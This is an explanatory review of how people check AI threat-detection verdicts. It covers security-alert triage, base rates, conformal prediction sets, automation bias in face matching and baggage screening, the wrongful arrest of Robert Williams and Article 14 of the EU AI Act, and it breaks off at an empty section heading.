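# Explanations and conformal prediction as aids to human checking of AI threat detections

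## What the analyst has to check, and what the two aids promise

Automated threat detection uses software, today mostly machine-learning models, to search large amounts of material for the few items that could do harm. The material may be files, emails, network connections, X-ray images of luggage or the faces of people passing a camera. The system raises an alert when its rules or model rate an item as suspicious enough, and in many organisations a person then has to confirm or reject the alert. Researchers have proposed two aids to help that person. An explanation accompanies the verdict and should show why the system reached it. Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that replaces the single verdict with a set of possible labels and guarantees, under one assumption about the data, how often such sets contain the right label.

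### Checking alerts against the clock

In computer security, the person who checks is an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and investigates alerts. These teams are small. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a nine-member team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and examined 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived per day, and about 0.01% of all the alerts were related to a successful attack.

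Analysts don't read all 134,000 of a day's alerts, because SOCs first use filters to discard most of them. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper about automating attack investigation, reports that hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remained after filtering at a working SOC. Its user study found that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. Even 200 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours, the full working day of about four people. Past cases often don't help, since more than half of the 596 alerts in the paper's sample were first occurrences.

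Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe analysts coping by using rules that suppress whole categories of alert, skimming by severity, and relying on the severity score the tool assigned. The last habit matters most here, because an analyst who sorts alerts by the tool's score is no longer checking the tool's judgment.

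Analysts also get poor feedback. An analyst who closes a real attack as harmless does not learn of the mistake unless somebody later finds the intruder by another route. At the Illinois SOC, staff detected 66% of the true attacks on the same day, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average. These figures cover only the attacks that the SOC discovered, so they leave out any mistakes that never came to light.

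### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events and that 0.1% of them, ten events, are threats. It catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, which would look excellent in a product brochure. The ten threats yield about 10 true alerts. The 9,990 harmless events yield about 100 false ones. So an alert is real with probability

$$P(\text{threat}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.001\times 0.99}{0.001\times 0.99+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.09,$$

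or roughly 9%. The 99% figure answers a different question, namely how probable an alert is when the event really is a threat. To turn one into the other takes Bayes' theorem and the base rate, the share of all examined items that really are threats.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works this out for a hypothetical small computer network that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion touches ten records, so 20 records in the million are evidence of an attack. Even if a detector caught all 20, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms were real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the 1-in-100,000 false alarm rate. The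 same holds for the 10,000 events above, where halving the false alarms would raise the share of real alerts from 9% to about 17%, while catching every threat would leave it at 9%.

Axelsson worried about how this affects the person on duty. He had no experiments from computer security to draw on, so he used studies of plant control rooms and concluded that most operators would come to distrust the device even if only half its alarms were false. Ndichu and colleagues still count the low base rate among the main causes of alert fatigue, and they cite the 0.01% from Illinois as a modern example.

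People are bad at doing this calculation intuitively. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example from medicine. If 1% of a population has breast cancer and a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result is right only about 7% of the time. Even physicians have mistaken the sensitivity for the answer. Someone new to a SOC who hears that the detector is "99% accurate" could easily make the same error. With experience, analysts learn to expect false alarms, perhaps too strongly. An analyst who has closed ten harmless alerts in a row has good statistical grounds for expecting the eleventh to be harmless, but that is a poor reason not to check it.

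Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives* and found that most supposed false positives were benign triggers, which are correct alarms about behaviour that has a legitimate reason in that organisation. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of their alerts as benign triggers and attributed at least another 27% to real attacks that failed. A better detector of port scans would still raise an alert when the company scans its own ports. In such cases, the analyst contributes knowledge of the organisation, which the detector may never have received as input.

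Analysts cannot find a threat by checking alerts if the threat raised none. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 true attacks in Illinois that overlapped with the alert records. Neither aid helps with such threats unless the organisation also applies it to items the detector let through.

### Two ways for the check to fail

Over-reliance, also known as automation bias, means accepting a wrong verdict from the machine that the person could have caught. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, overruling a verdict that was correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define the two in nearly these words, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) observes that the traditional view treats both as failures to verify. Over-reliance on a false alarm wastes hours of investigation or locks out a legitimate user.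 Accepting a verdict that a threat is harmless lets the threat in, as does overruling a true alert.

How often the person agrees with the machine is a nearly useless measure of checking, because an analyst who accepts everything from a good detector will often be right without having checked anything. Von Felten and colleagues therefore use a design in which the person judges first, sees the machine's verdict and then judges again. Sound self-reliance is measured by the share of right first answers that the person keeps when the machine is wrong. Sound reliance on the machine is measured by the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the machine is right. Cases where the two agreed from the start give no information about reliance.

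This work is careful, but it applies only partly to a SOC. An analyst rarely has a first opinion, because she learns of the event from the alert itself. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used a sequential design of this kind, and 20 recruited novices. Their results may not apply to someone who has triaged alerts for years.

Plain accuracy is also misleading, for the reason Axelsson gave. In the example, an analyst who rejects all 110 alerts is right about 100 of them, which is 91% accuracy, but misses all ten threats. A better test of an aid is whether analysts who have it catch more of the machine's errors than analysts who don't, without rejecting more of its correct verdicts, and how much time this takes. One extra minute per alert, at 200 alerts a day, adds three hours and twenty minutes of work daily.

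### What an explanation should add

An explanation should connect the traffic or file the detector examined to what the analyst knows about the purpose of the organisation's machines. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) used a case in which an internal server ran a scheduled vulnerability scan. The server probed other machines and set off 15 alerts drawn from 2,034 logged events in four hours. "Port scanning" correctly describes this activity but doesn't tell the analyst what to do. An explanation that singled out the source address would lead her to check the asset database and find that the address belongs to the company's own scanner.

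Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases of this sort, taken from that SOC's own alarms, and asked for a decision and a reason. The decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of the reasons matched the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was associated with better reasons. Twelve people in one SOC are too few to estimate a rate for the profession, and the researchers don't claim one. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a correct decision is weak evidence that the analyst really checked the alarm. An explanation could help analysts identify the cause, and according to the same paper, they look for tools that explain why an alarm went off or what its root cause was.

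An explanation is meant to help the analyst notice when a verdict is wrong. If it instead makes every verdict more convincing, the analyst will accept more correct verdicts but also more incorrect ones, and the check is no better than before. An explanation can also have low fidelity, meaning that it doesn't match what the model computed, and the analyst then checks a reason the model didn't use.

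### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction comes from work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their group in the 1990s. It turns the numbers a classifier already produces into a set of labels with a known long-run error rate, but gives no reasons for them. A typical classifier gives each possible label a number between 0 and 1. These numbers add up to 1, so they look like probabilities, but they are often unreliable. For example, a model may give 0.95 to labels that are right only 80% of the time.

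The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, described in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). The method needs a trained classifier and $n$ labelled examples that were not used in training, called the calibration data. The user picks an error rate $\alpha$, say 10%.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a label fits an item according to the model. The simplest is one minus the model's probability for that label, $s(x,y)=1-\hat f(x)_y$.
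2. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration example, and sort the $n$ scores from low to high.
3. Take as the threshold $\hat q$ the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new item, put into the set every label whose score is at or below the threshold: $C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$.

Say a SOC has 99 calibration alerts with known labels and accepts a 10% error rate. Then $(99+1)\times 0.9=90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.65. The model rates a new alert phishing 0.50, malware 0.40 and benign 0.10, which gives scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. Only phishing and malware fall under the threshold, so the analyst gets the set {phishing, malware}. A single verdict of "phishing" would not have shown that the model rated malware at 0.40.

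If the model had assigned 0.97 to phishing, the set would have been {phishing} alone. If it had assigned 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 to the three labels, every score would have exceeded 0.65 and the set would have been empty. An empty set marks an item that fits no label well. Setting a lower error rate makes the sets larger. At 5%, the threshold moves to the 95th smallest score; if that were 0.92, the set would also include benign and so contain all three labels. Below 1%, the threshold would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 scores. No such score exists, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label.

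### Why the guarantee holds

The coverage of a set is the probability that it contains the true label. For the recipe above, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any classifier, however bad its probabilities. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain why with a short argument about ranks.

If the new alert and the 99 calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, then the new alert's score for its true label is equally likely to hold any rank among the hundred scores. Ties aside, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is at or below the threshold and the true label is in the set. This holds regardless of the model's quality, which affects only the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores of pure random noise would give valid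 coverage, though the sets would be useless.

Exchangeability is the only assumption about the data. Bellotti and Zhao (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* that it is weaker than the usual assumption that all examples are independent draws from the same distribution. It is still a strong assumption for security data. If attackers switch to a technique that the model handles badly, the new scores will tend to rank near the top when placed among the calibration scores. The ranks are then no longer equally likely, and coverage can fall below 90% without any sign of it in the calibration data.

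Alerts also come in clumps. In one intrusion that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a single compromised server set off 1,069 alerts for the same kind of login attempt. Including all of them in a calibration set adds more than a thousand rows, but provides closer to one example's worth of information about the next attack. Coverage also depends on the labels in the calibration data. If hurried analysts assigned them, then nine times in ten the prediction sets will contain the label a hurried analyst would have given, whether or not that label is correct.

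### What the 90% refers to

The stated rate is an average over many alerts and many possible draws of calibration data, so it does not apply to the particular set on the screen. Sets for hard alerts may be right far less often than the stated rate, because the average also includes easy alerts whose sets are nearly always right. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers occasionally get this wrong, and even specialists can easily make the mistake. In an example with four diseases, Bellotti and Zhao write that a 95% set of B and D "means that the disease is either B or D with 95% probability", which is the reading Hullman and colleagues warn against.

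With a small calibration set, coverage also depends on which examples happen to be drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage a user gets from one fixed calibration set. For 99 examples and a 10% target error rate, coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a SOC could well have 86% coverage without knowing it. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

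When threats are rare, a system can meet a target for marginal coverage, which is coverage over all inputs taken together, and still miss every threat. Suppose 1% of items are threats and the system always answers {benign}. Its prediction sets contain the true label for 99% of items, which is above a 90% target, but they never contain the true label for a threat. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) states more generally that the standard procedure does not usually deliver coverage within each class.

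Class-conditional coverage is the stronger property: the set contains the true label at the stated rate among true threats, and also among truly benign items. It implies marginal coverage, as *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) notes, while the reverse does not hold. The way to get it is to sort the calibration data by true class and compute a separate threshold for each. At the time of use nobody knows the true class, so the procedure tries each label in turn and compares its score with that label's own threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) writes this out for two classes:

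$$C(x)=\{\,y\in\{0,1\} : s(x,y)\le q_y\,\}.$$

Suppose the model tends to underrate threats, the rare class, and calibration corrects for this with thresholds of 0.20 for benign and 0.85 for threat. An item with a threat probability of 0.05 gets {benign}. At 0.18, both labels are within their thresholds, so the set is {benign, threat}. At 0.25, the benign score is 0.25, which is over its threshold, so the set is {threat}, even though the model gives benign three times the probability of threat.

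The correction needs examples of threats, which are rare. At a 10% error rate, the rounding rule requires at least nine calibration threats; with eight or fewer, the threshold is infinite and every set includes "threat". Nine is only the minimum, and *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) warns that thresholds from few samples are noisy and often produce overly large sets. If 1% of items are threats, a random sample needs about 100,000 labelled items to include the 1,000 threats that would keep coverage for that class within a couple of percentage points of the target.

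### Two classes leave little to say

Many detectors decide only between threat and benign, so a prediction set can contain either label, both or neither. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) argues that sets are most useful where there are many classes, since they cut a long list down to a few labels that a person can verify. With only two classes, there is no long list to shorten, and a set with both labels means that the model can't separate them at this error rate. That may be a good reason to pass the item to a person (deferral), but it doesn't help the person decide. Even with more classes, a set leaves the choice open. Cresswell (2025), in *Conformal Prediction*, points out that a system generally needs a single answer before it can act automatically, so it is natural to show sets to people.

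A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other items, which are the ones that look settled. If the overall error rate is 10% and 30% of items receive both labels, the error rate among the remaining 70% is about 14%.

The low base rate is also still a problem. If class-conditional sets with a 10% error rate are applied to the 10,000 events from earlier, the guarantee is that, on average, at least nine of the ten threats will have "threat" in their set. But the same error rate allows about 999 harmless events to have sets without "benign", and if no set is empty, all of those sets are {threat}. An analyst who opened every {threat} item would then find a real threat about 1% of the time, compared with 9% for the plain detector. A much smaller error rate for the benign class would reduce these false alarms, but would also produce more sets that contain both labels.

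## Faces, aircraft and fake videos: people judging after a bare machine verdict

At a minimum, a system gives the person checking it a verdict such as "same person", perhaps with a score, but no reasons. Face matching is a good way to study how this affects human judgement. The person and the machine work from the same two photographs, so the person can form her own opinion, which a SOC analyst often can't do before reading the alert. Researchers also know the right answer for every pair, so they can count how often people catch the machine's mistakes.

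### How organisations use face matching

A one-to-one check tests whether a person is who she claims to be. An electronic passport gate photographs the traveller, turns that photograph and the one stored in the passport into lists of numbers, and computes how similar the lists are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the gate opens. A border officer watches for mistakes and deals with travellers the gate refuses.

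Officers find this comparison hard because they don't know the faces. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) puts the usual error rate at 10–20% with good photographs and above 30% with more realistic ones. In one test it cites, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers scored from 57% to 95%.

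The low base rate matters here too. According to the same paper, the European border agency Frontex requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and refuse fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. Suppose 100,000 people pass through in a day and ten of them are impostors. If the gates only just met the 5% limit and caught all ten impostors, they would also refuse about 5,000 genuine travellers, so about one in 500 refused travellers would be an impostor. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, warn that officers in this position may get used to explaining refusals away.

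In a one-to-many search, the software compares one face, such as a still from a security camera, with a database. It returns a list of the most similar faces, and a human reviewer decides whether the right person is among them. A large database contains many lookalikes and the search selects them, so the reviewer's job is harder than an ordinary comparison. Carragher and Hancock describe an experiment by White, Dunn and colleagues in which a commercial system drew the eight closest faces from a database of millions. Participants picked the right person 45% of the time when that person was on the list, and correctly rejected the whole list 45% of the time when the person was absent. Passport staff who used such software daily at work also made errors on more than half of the trials.

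### A label moves the threshold for saying "same"

A label reading "same person" could affect a judgement in two ways. It might draw attention away from the faces, so that people become worse at telling them apart. Or people might see the faces as well as before but require less likeness before they answer "same". Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Let $H$ be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and $F$ the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call "same". If $z$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, then

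$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold for saying "same"; the higher it is, the more alike a pair must look for people to say it.

Howard and colleagues gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces and a seven-point scale of certainty. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which some believed came from a computer and others believed came from another human. In each of these two groups, half of the volunteers saw one label for a given pair and half saw the other, so the labels were wrong half the time. The researchers excluded 33 people who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces.

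People called 19% of the different-person pairs "same" when there was no label, 25% when the label read "same" and 17% when it read "different". The criterion also shifted, from 0.16 without a label to 0.05 with "same" and 0.27 with "different". Sensitivity was 1.39, 1.24 and 1.38 respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals. The overlap doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed the same, but the shift in the criterion is much clearer. Overall accuracy stayed at 73–75%, as expected from labels that carry no information.

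People who see a label probably still look at the faces, but they also treat the label as evidence. That is reasonable with a good system, but they give a wrong label as much weight as a right one. Labels also had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human, even though 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a face, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

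### A good system does better without the person

The labels in Maryland were no better than coin flips, so that experiment can't show what happens with an accurate system. Carragher and Hancock tested this in five experiments with members of the British public recruited online. Each participant judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 pairs. In the second half, some saw a line such as "Computer says: same" under the question, while a control group got no help. In most of the experiments, participants knew exactly how accurate the system was, and all were told to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

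The verdicts came from a real neural network. It had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its verdicts to create errors. In the first four experiments, they reversed the verdicts on the pairs closest to the network's threshold, where a real error would be most likely. The table gives average percentages of correct answers.

| Verdicts shown | System alone | People before help | People with help |
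|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, verdict only | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 |
| Accurate system, verdict and similarity score | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Slightly weaker system, accuracy disclosed | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Slightly weaker system, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| Poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| Poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
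| Errors on pairs that people find easy | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Errors on pairs that people find hard | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 |

Every accurate system improved people's answers, but people would have scored higher still if they had accepted all its verdicts. In the first row, the system made two errors in 84 pairs, while the people it helped made about 14. At most two of those 14 can have come from accepting a wrong verdict, so the other dozen or so came from overruling a correct one.

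The bare verdict also made people worse at catching the machine's errors, so it fails the previous section's test of whether an aid helps people catch more of them. In the first experiment, accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs was 5 percentage points lower for same-person pairs and 15 points lower for different-person pairs than among people who saw those pairs without a verdict. These results rest on only four pairs of faces. The drop for different-person pairs is more worrying, because mistaking two people for one lets an impostor through.

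Howard and colleagues had suggested building systems whose mistakes are easier for people to notice, and the last two rows of the table come close to testing this idea. One system made errors only on pairs that at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly. The researchers predicted that people would correct these errors and so beat the machine, but they didn't. People were still less accurate on the easy pairs when the verdict was wrong, and they gained no more from this system than others did from one that failed on hard pairs.

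More encouragingly, the poor system's verdicts did not significantly lower people's accuracy, although they were little better than chance. This held even among participants who had been told only that the system was right on "most" trials. People can apparently form some idea of a system's overall quality as they use it, but that helps them much less in deciding whether a particular verdict is wrong.

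Trust changes the balance between the two kinds of mistake. In a later experiment with a similar design, 160 people worked with a system that was right 95% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. The 130 who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved more than the 30 who didn't, but were worse at catching its mistakes. Both groups judged an average of about 1.55 of the two pairs the system got wrong correctly when they saw no verdict. When they saw the wrong verdict, the trusting group got 1.06 right and the distrustful group 1.33. This comparison was exploratory and the distrustful group was small, so the exact gap is uncertain. Fifteen of the 160 people avoided both kinds of mistake and got every pair right.

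### Rare impostors, similarity scores and stated accuracy

Half of the pairs in these tests showed two different people, but very few travellers carry somebody else's passport. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an earlier experiment in which people working without machine help missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of the trials were mismatches, and nearly half when only 10% were.

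Their own test therefore had 16 mismatches among 160 pairs. Participants from London judged each pair first unaided and then with the output of a real system. They knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

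Sensitivity improved by about the same amount whether people saw the score or only the verdict. But those who saw only the verdict shifted their criterion further towards "match" and made more errors on mismatches. People who saw the score changed their confidence a lot when it was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. Those who saw only the verdict changed their confidence by about the same amount for every pair, including pairs with scores closest to the threshold.

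Mueller and colleagues recommend showing the score for this reason. Their results on the bias towards "match" support the advice, but they can't show that a score helps people catch errors, because the system was right on all 160 pairs. Overruling it was always a mistake. A participant who always agreed with the system would have scored 100%, but nobody in either group scored that high.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a system that did make errors. In one of their experiments, adding a similarity score to the verdict improved performance slightly and made people more certain of their answers, but did not help them reject wrong verdicts. Carragher and Hancock had found no significant benefit from adding the score. A score close to the threshold gives people a reason to look at the faces again, but doesn't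 show them anything they had overlooked.

In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the system was always about 93% accurate, but the 94 participants were told that it was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy. Average performance was highest when no figure was given, though the differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant. When the system's verdict was wrong, participants did worse than they did on average without its help. Part of that drop may be due to the faces themselves, since only 14 pairs had wrong verdicts and a real system tends to fail on pairs that people also find difficult.

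The same team set the share of mismatches at 50%, 10% or 5%, this time without telling participants. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people again leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare. Each condition had 40 pairs, so the 5% condition contained only two mismatches. The stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that rarity doesn't harm detection.

How hard the face pairs are seems to matter more than what people know about the system. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) recruited 320 people, each of whom judged 30 pairs from either a normal or a hard set. Those with machine help answered first, then saw a suggestion with its similarity score and could revise their answer. For some, the system was right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time throughout. For others, its accuracy changed during the task,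 either falling from 95% to 50% to 5% or rising in reverse. On the hard pairs, people were less accurate, more easily misled by wrong suggestions, and less able to tell a good system from a bad one.

This qualifies the encouraging result about the poor system. It also matters when a detector gets worse after deployment because the data have changed, since staff are least likely to notice the decline on difficult cases, where they most need the help.

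### Aircraft and fake videos

Most of these experiments showed small groups of volunteers only faces. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested a national security decision, identifying aircraft, on a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern also holds for staff, a short introduction to AI could make over-reliance worse. However, the participants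 were members of the public, and the experiment compared people who already differed in their background instead of training some of them.

The evidence on combining people with a machine is more favourable for fake videos. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked people whether videos were authentic or deepfakes, meaning videos manipulated with software. Participants answered, saw a leading detection model's prediction and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. But when the model was wrong, its prediction often made people less accurate than they had been on their own.

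People and the model were about equally accurate in that study but made different kinds of mistakes, so one had more opportunity to correct the other than in the face experiments. In those, the system was usually far more accurate than people and tended to do worse on the same pairs that people found difficult.

### Averaging two judgements, or showing one to the other

There is good evidence that people and face recognition systems can do better together. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues combined the judgements of human face examiners with those of an algorithm and got more accurate results than from either alone. The examiners rated the faces without first seeing the algorithm's answer, and a calculation then combined the two ratings, a method known as fusion.

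Averaging works because separate errors partly cancel out. Suppose the person's rating and the machine's rating have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

If the errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and averaging halves the variance. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only a tenth. In practice one judge is usually better than the other, so a fusion rule can use past performance to give the better judge more weight.

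Showing the person the machine's verdict spoils this in two ways. Her answer moves towards the verdict, as it did in Maryland, so her errors become more like the machine's. She also has to weigh the two judgements in her head for each pair, with little idea of how reliable either is. The dozen correct verdicts that people overruled in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment suggest that many give their own opinion too much weight.

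Separate judgements aren't fully independent either. In the same face set, people were more accurate on same-person pairs that the network rated as more similar, with a correlation of 0.56. On different-person pairs, they were somewhat less accurate when the network rated the two faces as more similar, though this correlation was weaker, at −0.27. Fusion may therefore improve accuracy less on the pairs where the machine is most likely to fail.

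Carragher and Hancock suggest fusion as a way to improve oversight, but add that an operator would still need a way to flag an outrageous error. Fusion also takes more labour, because an officer at a passport gate would have to judge every traveller, including those the machine has already accepted. This would be unworkable for a SOC with tens of thousands of alerts a day, although an organisation could do it for a small number of serious decisions, such as arrests.

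### The arrest of Robert Williams

Kashmir Hill described one such arrest in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020). In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through a one-to-many search, which produced the driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. The resulting report described the match as an investigative lead and warned that it was not probable cause for an arrest.

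The Detroit police then carried out a human check. They showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a loss-prevention contractor for the shop, and she picked him. But she had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video from which the still came. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Nobody had asked him beforehand where he had been on the day of the theft. At the police station he held the still next to his face to show that it was somebody else, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

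The contractor's choice depended heavily on the face search, although on paper it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had searched a huge collection of photographs for faces that resembled the still, and the police then asked someone who knew only the video which of six faces resembled the man in it. She was likely to choose Williams whether or not he was guilty, because the software had picked his photograph for its resemblance. Another comparison of the same images was unlikely to contradict the search, but evidence about where he was that day could have. In a 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, the Detroit police agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

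### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law addresses both over-reliance and the need for a second opinion. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of the risk of over-reliance. The experiments above suggest that awareness will not be enough, because participants had explicit instructions to correct the machine and still missed errors that most people would have caught alone.

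Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes one-to-many face searches. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as those at an ordinary passport gate. For law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law may set aside the two-person requirement as disproportionate. A case like that of Williams could therefore fall outside the rule in a country that had used this exception.

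Working "separately" keeps the two reviewers from influencing each other, but the text does not require either to judge the faces before seeing the machine's answer. If both start from the same match, they may well share the same bias, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems.

These duties will not apply to biometric identification until 2 December 2027. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules.

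## Airport baggage screening: verdicts that show where the threat is

An X-ray image of a cabin bag may contain dozens of overlapping objects, so the person checking it has to find the dangerous one before she can judge it. Airport detection systems help by drawing a frame around the suspicious area. The frame is probably the simplest explanation in daily security use, since it shows where the system detected something but not why.

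### From the X-ray image to the bag search

Airport screeners look at an X-ray image of each bag and decide, often within 15 seconds, whether it may pass. Two kinds of software assist them. Explosives detection searches for suspicious material. Organic and inorganic substances absorb high-energy and low-energy X-rays differently, so the machine can estimate what kind of material is in each part of the bag. Automated prohibited-item detection searches for objects such as guns and knives, using a model trained on labelled X-ray images. The model in Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, combines the two ideas. It first separates organic from inorganic material to pick out regions of the image, then classifies their contents.

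Modern explosives detection systems catch 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of harmless bags, according to Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. Airports handle alarms in one of two ways. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener examines the framed area of the X-ray image and decides whether the alarm is right. If she thinks it is false and sees nothing else wrong, the bag goes through. Under an automated decision, every bag that triggers an alarm goes to a second screener, who settles the alarm by opening the bag or testing it for traces of explosive.

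*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both procedures with screening without alarms, in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. The automated decision gave the best detection. It also sent slightly more harmless bags to a search, but the researchers considered the increase acceptable in daily operation. As in the face-matching experiments, people who could overrule the machine overturned some of its correct verdicts.

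### New screeners gain most from the frame

How much the system helped in those experiments depended heavily on the screener's experience. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, whose batteries, detonators and wires they had learned to recognise. The system improved only their detection of bare explosives, which lack these parts and can look like a harmless organic lump. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find more of both.

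Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, found a similar pattern with guns and knives. They tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, and gave half of each group an aid that they could switch off or set to frame either the whole bag or the suspected item. Students with the aid marked the correct position of 57% of the weapons, compared with 42% for students without it. Their sensitivity, $d'$, was 1.49 with the aid and 1.15 without. The professionals' sensitivity was about the same with the aid (2.33) as without it (2.29), and three of the 15 who had the aid never switched it on.

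The aid did shift the professionals' criterion, here the threshold for rejecting a bag, from 0.43 to 0.17. They became readier to reject bags without getting better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones, much like the volunteers in Maryland who saw a label under a pair of faces. (The paper's discussion describes the shift the other way round, but its table of results shows a lower criterion with the aid.)

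The professionals also agreed with the aid more often, rejecting 76% of the bags it flagged compared with 58% for students, though the two groups' ratings of their trust in it did not differ significantly. Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that experts are better at judging how reliable an aid is. But skill alone could produce the same figures, because a screener who ignored the aid and found most of the weapons herself would also agree with it most of the time. The aid never missed a weapon, so the experiment can't show what happens when people rely on one that does.

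### Why screeners dismiss true alarms

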